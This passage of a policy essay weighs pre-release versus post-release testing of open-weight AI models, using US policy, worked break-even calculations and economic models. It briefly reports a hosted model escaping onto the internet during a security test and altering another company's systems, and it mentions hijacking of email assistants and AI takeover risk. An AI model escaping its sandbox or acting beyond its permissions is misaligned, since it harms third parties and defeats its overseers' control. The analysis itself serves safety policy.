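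The American equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee oversees them all. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

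Mascellino's account does not mention open weights. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, so auditors could reasonably examine those releases too. But the auditor's task is to assess the company's controls, not to red-team its models. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI followed its own procedure for gpt-oss without checking whether the procedure had missed a flaw. Many of the controls would also stop working once the weights were public.

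The answer will depend on standards the companies have not yet agreed on. Mascellino reports only that they promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those standards could require an outside test of the final weights, including worst-case fine-tuning, before any signatory publishes them, but they would not apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

### The American dispute over open weights

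The US government's framework for testing advanced models before release is voluntary and excludes open-weight models. It resulted from an executive order Trump signed in early June 2026. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House has not published the framework, but people briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

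MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government to include open-weight models in its AI risk review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a model's ordinary use can be dangerous whether or not its weights are public. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the government has reason to check that a hosted Muse Spark will not break into other people's computers, that reason seems to apply equally when the weights are published. If anything, publishing them adds another reason, because Meta could not correct every copy afterwards.

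MacCarthy is less convincing about deliberate misuse. One objection is that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. He replies that fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards, but a closed model's provider can detect this and cut the customer off. MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail their review, and compares the ban to gun control, which can work even though some criminals ignore it. Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would probably obey such a ban, so dangerous weights would become harder to find. But copying a file is much easier than making a gun, and MacCarthy accepts that the US would need other countries, especially China, to cooperate.

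Opponents have a good argument that government review would burden small developers more than large ones. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to a review, while a start-up may have to delay its only product. Fortune reports that nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", which would add to the burden because small developers would have to ask whether the rules applied to them. Slowing the release of open models could also help the largest companies, since these models let other businesses adapt AI to their needs without depending on a few providers.

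The second objection is that American rules could miss the developers that cause the most concern. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, writes that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". A compulsory review could have a similar effect if American developers had to wait while Chinese ones published. Users who switched from a delayed American model to a less-tested Chinese one would not necessarily be safer. TechCentral.ie suggests that the administration exempted open models to help the United States compete with China.

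Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association have led the campaign for open models. Nvidia also launched an alliance with about 70 partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, to build open AI tools for cyber defenders, according to SmarterX. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it benefits when more companies can run their own. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not in the alliance, would benefit from restrictions on their open competitors.

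Both objections are stronger against bans than against testing. The government could spare small developers by reviewing only the most capable models, as the EU tries to do with its threshold. It can also test foreign models without their developers' cooperation, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 before the weights came out. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, predicts that a rushed ban on Chinese models would fail because it could not recall downloaded weights and would look arbitrary without published evidence. The article recommends starting with public tests and voluntary standards, which cloud companies and government buyers could then require. If the results justified restrictions, the government could use existing powers over foreign technology to bar American companies from hosting particular models.

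Congress may eventually make some testing compulsory. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It is unclear how the bill would treat open weights.

### Who pays for the tests

Rules matter because a developer has limited financial reason to test thoroughly without them. It pays for the tests and loses sales and attention while it waits for the results. If it skips the tests, most of the harm from a flaw found later falls on other people.

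Suppose a test would cost a developer $2 million, including the delay, and would reveal a flaw the developer could fix before release. Without the test, attackers hijack the email assistants of 1,000 companies, and each company loses $10,000. The test would prevent $10 million in losses, but the developer might recover only a small part of that through a better reputation, so a purely commercial developer would release the weights without testing.

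Providers of hosted models face the same temptation, but they deal with more of the consequences. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI's own customers complained and its staff had to undo the change. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear from the people who run it. Tse and colleagues also note that it is unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies such a model to do harm.

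Companies that host open-weight models could pay for tests and spread the cost over many customers, but they do not always want to. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety testing to the customer. If 1,000 customers each tested the same model, they would pay for the same test 1,000 times, but it is more likely that the largest few test it and the rest assume somebody else has.

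The EU's Code assigns the cost to the developer, which must give outside evaluators the access, time and other resources they need. The developer is the right party to pay, but it also gets to choose its evaluators, who may hope for more work. It must explain its choice to the AI Office and include any available reports from the evaluators, which should discourage it from choosing an obviously weak evaluator.

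Publicly funded testers do not depend on the developer for their income. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations at CAISI, including of Chinese models. That is about 15 times the estimated cost of training gpt-oss-120b once, and every buyer could use the tests. A government could also charge developers a fee and choose the testers itself, so that the companies that profit from the release would pay for the testing.

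None of these arrangements compensates developers for the delay. If one developer waits six weeks for test results and a rival publishes a similar model in the second week, the first loses customers and the public gains little protection. A rule that applied to both would remove most of that disadvantage. The EU's rules currently come closest to such a rule, but they are new, and a developer can still publish its weights before the AI Office has read any test results.

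## How much more is a finding worth before release than after it?

Delaying a release for testing makes sense only if finding a flaw before release prevents much more harm than finding it afterward. Nobody has measured this difference for open-weight models. A simple calculation with only illustrative numbers can still show what it depends on.

### A worked example

Suppose an open-weight model has a flaw that lets strangers hijack email assistants. The flaw does harm h each month across all copies, and people use the model for L months. Outsiders find the flaw after release, and the developer publishes a fix by month T. The fix can prevent harm only in the remaining L − T months, and only in the share of use, a, that adopts it, so the finding prevents a × h × (L − T) of harm.

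If outsiders find the same flaw before release, the developer can repair the weights before anyone has a copy. But the developer may ignore the report, so an early finding saves q × h × L on average, where q is the chance that the developer acts.

Let h = 1, L = 24 and T = 3, so the flaw does one unit of harm a month for two years and the fix arrives after three months. On a hosted model, every user gets the fix, so a = 1 and a finding made after release prevents 21 units of harm. On an open-weight model where the fix reaches only 30% of use, the same finding prevents 6.3 units. A finding made before release that the developer acts on prevents 24 units in both cases.

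Early testers are fewer and have less time, so they are less likely to find the flaw. For the open-weight model, early testing still prevents more harm if it is more than 26% as likely as later testing to find the flaw, because 6.3 is 26% of 24. If the developer acts on only half of the findings it receives, the break-even rises to about 53%. The table shows how the break-even changes with adoption.

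| Share of use that adopts the fix | Harm a later finding prevents | Break-even if the developer always acts | Break-even if it acts half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (hosted) | 21 | 88% | 175% |
| 70% | 14.7 | 61% | 123% |
| 30% | 6.3 | 26% | 53% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 3% | 5% |

A break-even above 100% means early testing would have to be more likely than later testing to find the flaw. A provider that often ignores early reports may therefore do better relying on later testing of its hosted model.

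Publishing the fix faster would not help much with the open-weight model. At 30% adoption, even an immediate fix would save 7.2 units, only 0.9 more than a fix in month three. Doubling adoption to 60%, with the fix still in month three, would save 12.6 units. A developer with limited time should probably spend it on getting people to install the fix.

Economists have studied a similar choice in ordinary software. *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a software firm, unlike a maker of physical goods, can send one patch to every customer at almost no extra cost, so it profits from releasing a product with more bugs and investing more in repairs afterwards. *Patching the Cloud* finds that a vendor of hosted software does best to release even earlier, and with more defects, than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. Corrected weights also cost little to copy, but an open-weight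 developer cannot install them for anyone, so it has less reason to plan on later repairs. Both studies are about profit, though, and a developer that doesn't pay for the harm may release early anyway.

### How realistic is 30%?

The nearest evidence on adoption comes from servers running Ollama, a program for running models locally. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and recorded which version each exposed server ran. Across five security flaws in Ollama itself, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the servers with a version older than the fix had upgraded at the same internet address by the end of the study.

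Old versions became less common much faster than those figures suggest. For one flaw, the share of servers running a version older than the fix fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. Few owners had upgraded, but old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Some of the servers that disappeared may have been the same machines at new addresses. This turnover counts towards *a*, which measures use rather than individual owners' behaviour. A guess of 30% within a few months is therefore not absurd.

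Turnover may do less to remove old models than old versions of Ollama, because someone who sets up a new server usually installs the current version of the program but chooses the model by name and may want an old one. Even with Ollama, turnover did not always reduce exposure. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared with a version older than the fix, and the share of servers exposed to one serious flaw from 2024 rose slightly over the year.

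Two years is a plausible working life. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Xu and colleagues still found it on exposed servers on 360 of the 362 days they scanned, up to February 2026. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that newer versions of DeepSeek's V3 had not fully displaced the original V3 and R1 among customers of hosting companies. One likely reason is that businesses have already tested their products and adjusted their prompts for the old version. The working life makes little difference to the comparison. With five years instead of two, the break-even at 30% adoption would rise only from 26% to 29%.

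A single adoption figure also combines users who want the fix with users who don't. If malicious users cause 40% of the harm, and half of the remaining use adopts the fix, a is 0.3 overall but close to zero for malicious users, because they do not install fixes. If a finding about deliberate misuse comes after release, new weights will therefore prevent almost none of the harm, though the finding may still help potential victims protect themselves.

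An early finding about misuse is not automatically worth 24 units either, because the developer has to respond in a way that works. Withholding the weights would work, but firmer refusal training would hardly help. So for misuse, q is the chance of an effective response, which may be much lower than the chance of any response.

### When publishing the flaw does net damage

The calculation so far leaves out attackers who learn of the flaw from the announcement. Suppose publication leads users who account for a share *a* of use to adopt the fix, but raises the harm from all other copies by a fraction *x*. As a share of the original harm, publication prevents *a* and adds (1 − *a*) × *x*, so it does net damage if *x* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 30%, publication does net damage when harm from the other copies rises by more than 43%. If *a* is 2.9%, the highest upgrade rate that Xu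 and colleagues measured, a rise of more than 3% is enough.

Harm in the unfixed copies would rise by the same 43% if attackers gave up on the fixed copies and put all their effort into attacking the rest. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economic model of when to publish software flaws, includes a similar effect, in which users who protect themselves with a workaround can make things worse for users who cannot, sometimes by enough to raise the total cost. With hijacked email assistants, probably not all attackers would switch targets, because an attacker who wants one company's secrets gains nothing by attacking another.

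Attacks on ordinary software can rise by far more than 43% after publication. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. If harm had risen by the same factor, publication would have done net damage even with 99.9% of users protected.

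But attack volume is a poor measure of harm. Bilge and Dumitras counted malicious files, many of which may have been repackaged copies of the same attack, and antivirus programs could start to recognise them after disclosure. The data are also old, from 2008 to 2011. The study is better evidence that attackers read announcements than that publishing was a mistake.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when attackers can search for them with little effort. Public weights and AI systems that invent attacks both reduce that effort. This is one way openness strengthens the case for publishing a flaw.

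The developer could also publish better weights without saying what was wrong with the old ones. *Network Security*, another economic study, points out that announcing a flaw along with an update helps hackers work out the flaw. Suppose 10% of use would adopt an unexplained update and 30% would adopt one with a warning. The warning then does net damage if it raises harm from the remaining old copies by more than 29%. The threshold would be 43% if nobody would update without the warning.

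### The value of waiting

Publishing weights is irreversible. In 1974, two economics papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate one by Claude Henry, considered irreversible projects such as building on wild land. Nobody can restore the land once it is built on, but waiting keeps both choices open, and people may learn in the meantime what the land is worth. A comparison of average costs and benefits that ignores this advantage of waiting will approve too many irreversible projects.

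Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics for two periods. Someone who must decide today picks whichever choice has the better average result. Someone who can wait picks the better choice after learning the facts. The value of waiting is the difference between the two:

average of the best result in each case − best of the average results

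This difference is never negative, because better information cannot make choices worse on average. Waiting can still be a mistake if the downsides of delay outweigh the value of the information.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth 10 units if the model is sound and does 30 units of net damage if it has a serious flaw, and that the chance of such a flaw is 20%. Publishing today is worth 2 units on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), and never publishing is worth nothing, so a developer that had to choose today would publish. If a test would reliably reveal the flaw, the developer could wait for the result and publish only if the model is sound, which is worth 8 units on average (0.8 × 10). Waiting therefore adds 6 units, and the developer should accept any delay that loses less than that.

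A test that caught the flaw only half the time would add 3 units. A perfect test would add nothing if the developer would publish the weights on the announced date whatever the result. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something while the decision is still open. Moonshot and Z.ai both kept to their announced dates, so any benefit from their hosted periods had to come from repairs or other people's preparations, not from the chance to call off the release.

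OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cautions that waiting can also do irreversible harm. A government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming. Similarly, a delay in publishing weights could leave defenders without a tool while attackers used something else. The chapter also cautions that few people have measured the value of waiting, and that it is not always large. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, it mattered considerably less than valuing the forest correctly. For open weights too, better estimates of ordinary harms and benefits might improve decisions more than a refined theory of delay.

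### What later testing has in its favour

Testing after release can involve far more people. Suppose that each of 600 teams, about as many as submitted flaws in the gpt-oss-20b contest, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 45%. For four expert organisations with a 5% chance each, it would be 19%, about two-fifths as high. By the earlier calculation, early testing by the four experts would prevent more harm if the developer always acted on their findings, but not if it acted only half the time.

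The experts do much better when they know where to look. If each had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, their combined chance would be 76%, well above that of the 600 teams. Testers already know to check whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, so a few specialists may be enough to test for those risks before release. A large and varied group is more likely to find an unexpected flaw, such as gpt-oss-20b's file-deletion problem.

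Some flaws appear only when people use a model for real work over weeks or months. Even expert testers have almost no chance of finding these before release, unless the developer lets people use a hosted version first.

A finding made after release can also improve the developer's next model. Suppose the next model would inherit the flaw and cause another 24 units of harm, and there is a 50% chance that the developer uses the finding to prevent this. That adds 12 units to the finding's value, whether outsiders made it before or after the first release. A late finding is now worth 18.3 units and an early one that the developer acts on is worth 36, so the break-even rises from 26% to 51%. Improving the next model is the strongest reason to keep testing models whose weights are already public.

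Those lessons may lose value as models become more capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, includes a version in which half of safety knowledge survives each step up in capability. If only half the lesson about hijacking carried over to the successor, the break-even would fall back to 41%. The paper also points out that later research may be more productive because stronger models can help with it, but that waiting for this help leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

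### What makes early testing worth less

Early testing loses much of its value against misuse if an equally capable model is already public, because withholding the weights would then prevent little harm. If a rival was going to publish one in six months, withholding would prevent six months of harm instead of 24. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies here too, since every developer could argue that withholding its own model would prevent little harm.

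The marginal-risk argument does not apply to flaws that hurt well-meaning users. A company that builds its email assistant on a hijackable model is no safer because other hijackable models exist. So developers should not use this argument as a reason to skip tests for such flaws.

Sometimes testers find a flaw that no one can fully remove. A repair that halved the number of successful hijackings would save 12 units instead of 24. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk of biological terrorism with an open-weight model by a factor of two or three. Early findings are still useful, but the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

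Early testing may also delay the release, and with it the model's benefits. Suppose early testing has a 30% chance of finding the email flaw and the developer has a 50% chance of acting on it, while later testing has a 90% chance of finding whatever flaw remains. Later testing alone saves 5.7 units on average. Early and later testing together save 8.4, so early testing adds about 2.7. If early testing delays the release by a month and a half, it is worthwhile only if the model's benefits are below about 1.8 units a month.

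That condition is hard to meet, since a popular model probably does much more good each month than any single flaw does harm. But testers look for many flaws at once, and if there were ten like this one, early testing would be worth the same delay for a model with benefits of up to 18 units a month. Hosting the model during the tests also reduces the benefits lost to the delay.

Open weights can also improve safety. The 2025 essay estimates that publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The author still thinks the release would probably do more good than harm, because researchers outside the AI companies could use the weights to study how to keep more powerful systems under control. The author puts the chance of an eventual AI takeover at about 30%, so even a small reduction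 in that risk would outweigh the deaths.

The conclusion depends on how much outside researchers would achieve with the weights, and the essay does not fully justify its answer. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is typical, a developer could publish a small model for researchers and hold back the large one with little harm to safety. The author calls the estimate of deaths quite uncertain and would not campaign for such a release.

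### A model of who is delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a more detailed model of the decision. It compares four policies:

- The developer keeps the model hosted and controls who can use it.
- Selected defenders get the model first, and the public gets the weights later.
- The developer publishes the weights immediately with safeguards that users can remove.
- The developer publishes them immediately with minimal restrictions.

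For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits over time, subtracts the harm, and counts later years less than earlier ones. Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing weights because nobody can recall them.

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get an equivalent some other way. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while volunteers who maintain free software might have to wait. Under Commey's starting assumptions, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, so withholding gives the attackers a head start. But it also stops opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, and they may do enough harm to justify withholding the model.

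Under these assumptions, giving defenders the model 1.72 years early is the best option, narrowly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of values and in 7.7% with a narrower range. The size of the benefits from open access affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

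The model is more useful for judging a short delay. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In the starting assumptions, defenders take nearly five months on average to turn access into protection. Under these assumptions, a two-week delay, like the one for GLM-5.3, gives a defender a 9% chance of being ready in time. A six-month delay gives a 60% chance, and an unlimited delay gives only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

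The developer in Commey's model chooses a policy at the start and sticks to it, so it never changes its plans in response to a flaw found during the delay. The model therefore leaves out the value of waiting that Arrow and Fisher described. Including that value would favour a delay, provided that outsiders tested the AI model during that time and the developer was willing to stop the release.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more definite answer to a narrower question by treating the release of a new model as a race between attackers exploiting software flaws and defenders patching them. Defenders have more steps to complete, since they must test a patch and wait for people to install it. Giving both sides a better model at once increases attacks without helping defenders much. Giving it to defenders first helps them, and the best head start is 24 weeks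 for a jump in ability like the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

That is about 12 times as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, but the figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. With one software flaw in the race instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how much the models speed up each step, so they asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and averaged the answers. They also chose a cost of delay that would make the best head start neither zero nor the maximum. The result supports a head start of months rather than days, but only if the real cost of delay is as low as they assumed.

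### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need for a real decision and that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers would act only because the weights were public, and how much harm they would do
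- how much extra protection comes from letting more people take part, and whether a more capable model helps attack or defence more cheaply
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. This does not fill the first gap, because the estimate compares release dates. An attacker may need more time to get a new model running, or less if he has stolen access to a closed one.

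The simple calculation needs three more numbers. The first is the share of use that moves to the corrected weights. A developer could estimate part of it by publishing a fix and asking the large hosting companies how many requests still went to the old version each month. This estimate would leave out people who run the model themselves, who are probably the slowest to switch.

The second is the chance that a developer acts on an early finding. OpenAI adopted half of the recommendations from METR and the other gpt-oss reviewers, which happens to be the same share as in the example. But those recommendations were about how to measure the model's risks, and a developer may respond differently to a report of a flaw that would delay a release.

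The third is how likely early testers are to find a flaw compared with everyone who comes later. Thinking Machines could help measure this by publishing a list of the flaws its four outside testers found in Inkling before July 2026. Researchers could then check how many of the flaws others have reported since were on the list.
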